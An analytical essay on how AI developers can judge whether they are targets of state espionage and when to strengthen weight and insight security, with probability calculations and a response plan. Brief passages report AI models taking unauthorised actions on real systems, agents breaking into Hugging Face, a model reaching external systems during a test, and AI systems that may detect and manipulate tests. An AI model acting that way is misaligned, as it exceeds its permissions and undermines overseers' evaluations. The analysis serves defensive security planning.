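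The White House's figure doesn't show whether the government is pursuing technology theft less vigorously. Suppose officials made 100 counterintelligence arrests one year, including 20 for stealing technology, and 142 the next, including 10 for stealing technology. Total arrests would have risen by 42%, while arrests for stealing technology, which matter most to an AI developer, would have halved. But other units may have taken over the strike force's cases, and the chip-smuggling charges show that prosecutors still pursue some people who try to obtain AI technology illegally.

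If enforcement has shrunk, a year without an official warning is less reassuring than before. Suppose the government would once have warned a developer in 30% of years when it was a priority target and in 10% of other years. A year without a warning would then lower the estimated probability that the developer is a target from 20% to 16%. If cuts halved both warning rates, to 15% and 5%, a year without a warning would lower it only to 18%. A warning would be as informative as before, because it would still be three times as likely in a year when the developer was a target.

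The number of public cases is a poor measure of what the government is doing. In November 2025, Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published findings on more than 100 web domains that he linked to fake recruiters for China. Most of the domains stayed online for months, and the FBI seized only 13 in June 2026. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, an FBI spokesperson told CNN that some of the bureau's measures may not be visible to the public. That may be true, but the FBI would also have reason to say it if it had done nothing else.

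The government may also withhold what it knows. Dorfman and Cadell cite a New York Times report that President Trump held back information about the chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a year because he feared damaging the company. The information concerned Huang's relationship with a woman whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox?* notes that investigators have not concluded that she was a spy, and China's government denies the allegation. The report suggests that officials might hesitate to warn a very valuable company. Even a private warning could reach the market if the company's lawyers decided that it had to tell investors.

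### Which disclosures report an event

Developers also make public statements about espionage, and these vary in how much they report.

| Disclosure | What it reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SweetSpecter's phishing | An event, with its method and outcome | The recipients' jobs |
| OpenAI on the hidden recorder | An event | Who, if anyone, received the recordings |
| Anthropic on job applicants with false identities | Repeated events | How many, when, and who was behind them |
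| Anthropic on state hackers and pressure on its staff | A possibility | Whether it has happened |
| OpenAI on being among the world's most targeted organisations | Attacks in general | How many, compared with whom, and how many by states |
| Dario Amodei on the theft of algorithmic secrets | A belief | Whether he knew of a case |

Anthropic made its disclosures in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares began trading in November 2026. Constantin quotes the company as saying that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by people seeking jobs under false identities. The company described most other threats as possibilities. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it warned that states or insiders could gain access to its data and models, and that outsiders could pressure its employees.

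The difference in tense is informative because of how companies write these documents. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out, so a large AI developer would mention state hackers whether or not it had seen any. But American courts have also allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. A company therefore has a reason to write "have been" if it knows of real cases, and to avoid the phrase otherwise.

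The false applicants are still weak evidence that Anthropic is a priority target. The quoted sentence doesn't attribute them to a state, and any employer that pays very high salaries will attract some people who lie about who they are.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. TechRider, relaying TechCrunch, reports that he described some algorithmic secrets as worth $100 million and only a few lines long. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and that they might be succeeding. He may have known of an attempt he couldn't discuss, but his audience couldn't tell whether he did or was making an informed guess.

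Some events become public only because outsiders reveal them. In October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data accessed included business contacts and basic user records, according to NDTV. Both accounts describe a break-in but give different impressions of how serious it was. In 2023 an outsider took details of the GPT-4 model from OpenAI, which said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Neither break-in is known to have involved a state.

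### Why companies talk about spies

A company with a motive to make a statement would probably make it whether or not it was true. This moves the statement's likelihood ratio towards 1, making it weaker evidence, though it may still be true.

In his remarks, Amodei asked the American government for more help. When TechCrunch asked Anthropic about them, the company pointed to its recent recommendations to the White House, which included working with intelligence agencies to improve developers' security. Amodei also supported strict controls on chip exports to China. Fear of Chinese espionage helps make the case for both policies, though that doesn't make the fear unreasonable.

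OpenAI described itself as one of the world's most targeted organisations when Reuters asked about current and former employees who said that management had put competition ahead of security. The company had an interest in saying so, because facing an exceptional number of attacks would make its security spending look more impressive and its failures more forgivable. Its spokesperson also grouped nation-states with insiders and criminals, and a company with a hugely popular product could be among the most targeted because of criminal attacks alone.

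Security companies benefit from alarm more directly. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-sponsored threats, says states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries, according to Constantin. Cathedral Systems gained publicity by hacking Anthropic, and Proofpoint sells email security. Their specific findings deserve more trust than their general claims, because other researchers can check a malicious file or a web domain.

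A disclosure is more credible when it embarrasses the company, as with OpenAI's admission that someone had bugged its executives' conference room. But the embarrassment doesn't help identify who was responsible.

### Former intelligence officers and closed offices

Developers have spent heavily on security, which is stronger evidence of concern than public statements. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director, and the former senator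 Roy Blunt.

These appointments could be a response to a private warning, but they have other likely explanations. A fast-growing company needs more security staff, and one that wants government contracts benefits from advisers whom officials know and trust. OpenAI hired Mahairas more than a year before it found the recorder, so that discovery can't have been the reason. If a leading developer would make such hires in 80% of years when it was a priority target and in 65% of other years, the ratio is 1.23 and an outsider's 20% estimate rises to 24%.

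Restricted offices are just as ambiguous. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab. That would slow down a spy, but it would also help stop research plans from leaking to competitors.

A sudden change in security can also mislead observers, even though it looks more suspicious than a steady build-up. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. In July OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had broken into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems. Either incident would explain the move, though an outsider might have suspected that a government had warned the company about a foreign service.

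The head of security knows why her own company hired people and locked doors, so she learns nothing new about the threat from those decisions. But the hires can change how much she should infer from the absence of a government warning. Any former officials among them know whom to call, and some may still hold the clearances needed for a classified briefing. Suppose their help raised the chance of a government warning reaching her from 30% to 60% in years when the company was a priority target, and from 10% to 20% in other years. If she initially put the probability that the company was a priority target at 20%, a year without a warning would then lower her estimate to 11% instead of 16%.

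## When the signs show that a security level is out of date

Suppose the head of security has weighed the phishing, the recruiters and the official warnings, and thinks there is a 38% chance that some state has made her company a priority target. She still has to decide whether to spend more on protection.

A security level is out of date when a developer is likely to face attacks that the level can't stop, and the expected loss is large enough to justify more protection. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights next month has little reason to spend more on protecting them, even if foreign intelligence services are trying to steal them. And a developer with a very valuable model doesn't need SL4 if the only people trying to steal it are criminals whom SL3 can stop.

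A security level can go out of date even if a state's priorities don't change. Anthropic described three ways this could happen in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Attackers could have more places to try as the company adds computing power from providers whose security varies, AI models could improve faster than defences mature, and stealing the weights could become more attractive as developers close off other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation. None of these changes has to produce a phishing email or a suspicious recruiter, so a lack of signs doesn't show that an old level is still adequate.

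### What triggers stronger security now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tied stronger security to what their models can do. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping to create dangerous weapons, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

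The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns models that could automate research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It recommends that any developer past that threshold make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even from groups backed by leading states. It thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

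The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects and monitor its internal AI development much more closely. SL4 may also be too low. RAND meant it to stop a leading state's standard operations, but a state might mount a top-priority operation to obtain a model that can automate AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

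Anthropic calls the current protections for its most capable models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists the attackers ASL-3 isn't meant to stop: "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. In August the company again excluded states with novel methods of attack, and said no leading developer could yet stop them.

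The February wording makes signs of escalation relevant. If Anthropic had good evidence that a state had singled it out, it would know that ASL-3 doesn't cover that attacker. But none of the policy's four thresholds depends on such evidence. Anthropic says the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers, so the evidence could affect how strong the response should be, though only after a model crosses a capability threshold.

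OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

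Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025. Nevo wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Without a benchmark, outsiders can't tell which attackers OpenAI means to stop. For models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, which isn't enough to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. DeepMind may have changed that plan since.

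| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers the protection isn't meant to stop | Is observed targeting a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | States that specifically target it, about ten state-level groups, sophisticated insiders | Not among the four thresholds |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Unclear without a benchmark | Not among the capability triggers |
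| Google DeepMind (2025) | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with causing mass casualties | At SL2, criminal syndicates, insiders and states | Not in the trigger Nevo describes |

Companies also tighten security after something goes wrong. eWeek reports that OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. No foreign state was behind these events, but a company that can respond to an incident involving its own models could also respond to a foreign service's attempt to reach its weights.

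### The probability at which an upgrade pays

An upgrade is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger security would cost $500 million and a theft of the weights would cost $20 billion. A top-priority operation would have a 60% chance of success against the present defences and a 20% chance against the improved ones. If p is the probability that the company is a priority target, or will become one while the upgrade is in use, the upgrade prevents an expected loss of

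p × (0.6 − 0.2) × $20 billion = p × $8 billion.

That exceeds $500 million once p is above 0.5 / 8, or 6.25%.

The threshold is low because a theft would cost forty times as much as the upgrade. A company that considers itself safe this year could still exceed it, because the upgrade would last several years. If the chance of becoming a priority target is 2% each year and the years are independent, the chance over four years is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%.

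The upgrade would also hinder routine operations. If it cut their combined chance of success from 3% to 1%, it would save an expected $400 million even if no state ever made the company a priority. That saving would lower the threshold to about 1.3%.

Waiting for signs raises the threshold. Suppose the upgrade takes 18 months and that, once the signs appear, any theft is equally likely to come at any time in the next 24 months. Three quarters of thefts would then happen before the upgrade was ready, so it would prevent an expected loss of only p × $2 billion, and p would have to exceed 25%.

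The signs would also raise p, but a company that waits for them can lose far more in protection than it saves in unnecessary spending. If a company that starts at 20% begins the upgrade at once and finishes in time, its expected net gain is 0.2 × $8 billion − $500 million, or $1.1 billion. If it waits until it sees the precise phishing campaign in the earlier example, its estimate rises to 38%, but the expected net gain from starting then is only about $270 million. It would see such a campaign only 26% of the time, so waiting is worth about $70 million overall.

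At a starting probability of 5%, beginning the full upgrade at once would lose $100 million on average, so waiting makes more sense. The phishing campaign alone would raise the estimate to 12%, which is too low to justify starting the upgrade late, but the campaign and an independent official warning together would raise it to 34%, which is high enough.

A company in that position could also pay in advance for the slowest parts of the work. Suppose spending $50 million now on designs, permits and supplier agreements would shorten the remaining work from 18 months to six. A company that waited for signs would then lose only a quarter of the benefit, and the remaining $450 million would be worth spending once p exceeded 0.45 / 6, or 7.5%. The phishing campaign alone would be enough to justify that spending. With these figures, the chance to act on such a campaign is worth about $53 million,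 barely more than the preparation costs. The preparation would be worth more if the company had several good ways to detect escalation.

A company may also reasonably reject an upgrade that would benefit the country as a whole. Nevo points out that developers bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack on their systems. For example, a foreign state might plant a backdoor for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. If only $4 billion of the $20 billion loss fell on the developer, its threshold would be 31%, while a government that counted the whole loss would want the upgrade at 6.25%.

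### What takes days and what takes years

Some protections are quick to strengthen. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity by its models. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer could use a similar rule for a suspicious export of weights by an employee.

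In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. Responding faster would have made little difference to the total exposure, but noticing the contractors a week earlier would have halved it.

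| Time needed | Steps | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Pause suspicious activity, close an account, disconnect a supplier | OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Anthropic's 90-minute response |
| Days to weeks | Remove people's access to the weights, replace keys, require a second approver for more actions | A judgement, assuming that the company already has the tools |
| Months | Strengthen many internal systems, centralise monitoring | Anthropic was already working on a broad security upgrade in May 2026 and aims to achieve most of it by July 2027 |
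| Years | Build secure facilities, obtain chips with better protection, set up a vetting programme | The SL5 standard |

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first version of the SL5 standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. They concentrated on measures that take years to put in place, because developers can't add these at short notice. The task force wants leading developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of activating it within six months of deciding to. This is a much more ambitious way of doing the slow work in advance.

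The standard would place AI development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The most valuable weights would sit in separate enclaves inside it, where only tested and signed code could run. Physical limits on data leaving each enclave would make it hard to steal the weights even if other defences failed. Staff could enter the protected areas only in pairs or with an escort, through interlocking doors. These areas would have walls that block radio signals, no wireless devices and normally no windows.

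A company can't rent such a building within a month of a suspicious email. The chips may take even longer. Under the standard, an AI chip must keep the weights encrypted until they are inside it and protect them even if someone has taken over the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this protection. They also say that hardware security features take years to develop, so a developer must talk to its chip suppliers while they are still designing the product.

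Nevo estimated in 2025 that a national programme to make SL5 possible would take two or three years. The government would first build small facilities that could run models but not train them. Engineers would use these to test equipment and train staff, and the facilities could also protect a model in an emergency if it was recognised as critical only after training. If warning signs came late, a developer could move its weights into a finished facility much faster than it could build one.

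### Whether SL5 is attainable

The task force is more optimistic about SL5 than RAND was in 2024, but Thiergart and colleagues leave large questions open. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a leading state. If the links can't, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on physical storage devices, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

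Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and studied which changes would take longest, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the work went into testing how much such security would reduce productivity. The prototypes are evidence that staff can do some of their work on an isolated network. They don't show that the network could keep a state out, because Anthropic gave less attention to physical security.

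A developer can decide to spend money without first settling whether SL5 is fully attainable. If the $500 million upgrade cut a top-priority operation's chance of success only from 60% to 45%, it would still be worth its cost as long as the probability of facing such an operation was above about 17%. The same reasoning applies to an incomplete version of SL5.

But the full version would cost far more than $500 million. Nevo expects highly secure data centres to require tens of billions of dollars. If one cost $20 billion and cut the chance that an attempted theft succeeds from 60% to 20%, a successful theft would have to cost more than $50 billion to justify the spending, even if the developer was certain to be a priority target. Few companies could make that case to their shareholders, which helps explain why Nevo wants the government to own the facilities and share their operation with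 industry.

### Capability, targeting or both

A capability trigger is practical because a developer can test its own model before release, and a foreign service can't hide the result the way it can hide its own plans. The developer can also prepare as a threshold approaches. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on ASL-3 before any of its models required it. OpenAI added security controls in June 2025 as its models approached High capability in biology.

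A capability trigger can't detect a change in a state's priorities, though. If a foreign service spent a hundred times more on targeting a developer, the developer's test results would not change. The tests are also becoming less useful. By August 2026, models were scoring so highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that the tests could no longer measure further progress.

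Developers could also have models with this capability before they can protect them properly. Anthropic thinks its systems might plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming to have the protection ready in 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, the gap would last at least a year. It would last longer for a developer that waited until its models reached the threshold before starting to build the protection.

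The main argument for acting on observed targeting is that strong security is expensive and slows research, so a developer that no state has singled out would rather avoid it. Signs of targeting can also show a developer where to spend its security budget, which a capability test can't do. If an intruder has tried to reach the weights through three suppliers, the developer should improve supplier security before office security.

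Late warning is the main weakness of this approach. In the earlier example, a developer detected no sign in 70% of the years when it was a priority target. If it acted only on signs, it would do nothing in those years. A sign may also appear only after a model's weights have been stolen. Stronger security would be too late for those weights, but it can still protect the next model, which may be worth more.

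False alarms matter less for cheap, temporary measures than for expensive ones. At a starting probability of 20%, about 62% of the precise phishing campaigns in the earlier example would occur when the company was not a priority target, so building a shielded data centre after each one would be absurd. But if a freeze on moving weights between sites costs $10 million a week in delayed research, a two-week freeze during an investigation would cost $20 million. A permanent freeze would cost $520 million a year, which is more than the upgrade would cost.

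A foreign service that knew the rule could trigger a freeze with a few well-chosen emails, costing the developer $20 million while spending almost nothing itself. The developer can make this harder by keeping its exact triggers secret, putting a time limit on each freeze and requiring evidence that is hard to fake before taking expensive steps. Capability tests can also be manipulated. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and managers who are eager to release a model have a motive to interpret the results generously.

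One objection to any trigger is that upgrading security slows research. If the upgrade also delayed research by an amount worth $300 million, its threshold would rise from 6.25% to 10% for an early start and from 25% to 40% for a late one. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic cited this problem when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that the leading companies jointly commit to stronger security in their published safety policies, starting with their internal models. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since developers need not use them all at once. That is a good argument for preparing the protections, but switching them on would still slow research.

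Forecasts of capability are the better basis for planning security work that takes years, because a developer can make them before any attacker reveals itself. Signs of targeting are more useful for deciding on measures that take days, though they can also change the order of the longer projects. For example, a private government warning about physical surveillance would be a reason to finish a secure building before new monitoring software.

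Acting on either trigger is better than requiring both. If both were required, a developer whose models had crossed a threshold would still have to wait for a sign, and one that had seen strong signs would have to wait for its models to improve. Having two separate triggers does create more chances for a false alarm and gives managers more rules to argue about.

### Which asset a sign points to

More protection for the weights may be the wrong response, because a state may want other information. A recorder like the one OpenAI found in a conference room can capture a researcher explaining why the latest training run worked, though it can't capture the weights.

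Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of knowledge an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They can leak through a conversation or a screen visible to a visitor.

Limits on outgoing data illustrate the difference. If a developer allows one megabyte per second to leave a secure network, a thief needs about 23 days to remove two terabytes of weights, which gives the security team time to notice. An insight described in two kilobytes of text would get out in two thousandths of a second, or the thief could memorise it and avoid using the network at all.

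RAND's study therefore defines five separate security levels for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker. A developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights. Finding a hidden recorder would be a reason to reconsider that choice. The developer couldn't keep moving money away from the weights indefinitely, though, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection for the weights as a foundation for protecting insights.

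Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know a complete secret. If each person who knows a technique has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86% when 2,000 employees know it (1 − 0.999^2,000) and about 4% when 40 do. Researchers would lose time, though, because someone on another team might have already solved their problem and be unable to tell them.

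The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At level 3, a developer classifies its information, divides its networks and sets up a programme to detect insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are much more disruptive and can involve shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting secrets than when protecting weights, because the secrets are part of everyday work. They also think some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and advise developers that might eventually need them to start planning facilities and staff vetting now.

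A single sign may concern several assets. A recorder in an executive meeting room could pick up the names of the people who control the weights, or the company's position in a business negotiation. The head of security should find out which meetings took place in the room before she decides what to protect.

### Responses agreed in advance

A company will respond better to these signs if it agrees on its responses before any appear. Executives who are about to release a model will be reluctant to believe evidence that would delay it, and a security team that has just found a hidden recording device may want to lock down everything. For each step, a written plan should name the person who can order it, the most it may cost and the date it expires unless someone renews it. The company should rehearse the plan, because the first attempt to cut off a supplier often reveals that an essential system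 depends on that supplier.

The table gives an example of such a plan. A company could take the immediate steps within days if it already had the necessary tools. The longer-term steps depend on the checks and on whether the revised probability exceeds the threshold for each measure.

| Sign | What to check | Immediate response | Longer-term response if the checks support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing or routine scans | Whether the filters and software updates are working | Block the messages and fix known flaws | None |
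| Phishing aimed at the few people who control the weights | Whether their roles were public, and whether old records show earlier attempts | Inspect their devices and require a second approver for more actions | Reduce the number of people with access and bring forward weight security work |
| A login attempt that uses an unpublished system name | Whether the name appeared in a certificate log, job advertisement or talk | Treat it as a possible break-in and search the logs | Rebuild the affected systems and look for an inside source |
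| Similar recruitment offers to several members of one team | Whether one group made all the offers, and what it asked about | Brief the team and offer confidential help | Divide sensitive knowledge among more people |
| A hidden recorder | Who entered the room, what people discussed there, and whether anyone directed the person responsible | Search similar rooms and move sensitive meetings | Raise the security level for insights |
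| A state-linked account that asks about the developer's staff or systems | What else the account asked, and whether other developers have seen similar questions | Warn the employees concerned and preserve the records | Strengthen the systems named in the questions |
| Large-scale distillation | Whether a government ordered it, and whether the accounts also asked about internal systems | Close the accounts and improve detection | Review weight security, since theft may become more attractive |
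| A supplier break-in in which the intruder looked for the developer's data | Whether the intruder searched for other customers' data too | Disconnect the supplier, replace keys and set alerts on the old ones | Change supplier or bring the work in-house |
| Someone following employees | Whether the employees have access to the same system | Call the police and arrange safe transport | Improve protection at homes and offices |
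| A private government warning that names the company | Where the information came from, which asset it concerns and how many companies received it | Freeze large transfers of weights for two weeks | Start or accelerate the upgrade that protects the named asset |
| No signs for a year | Which systems, people and months the team actually examined | Fill the gaps in monitoring | Continue the slow work that forecasts of capability justify |
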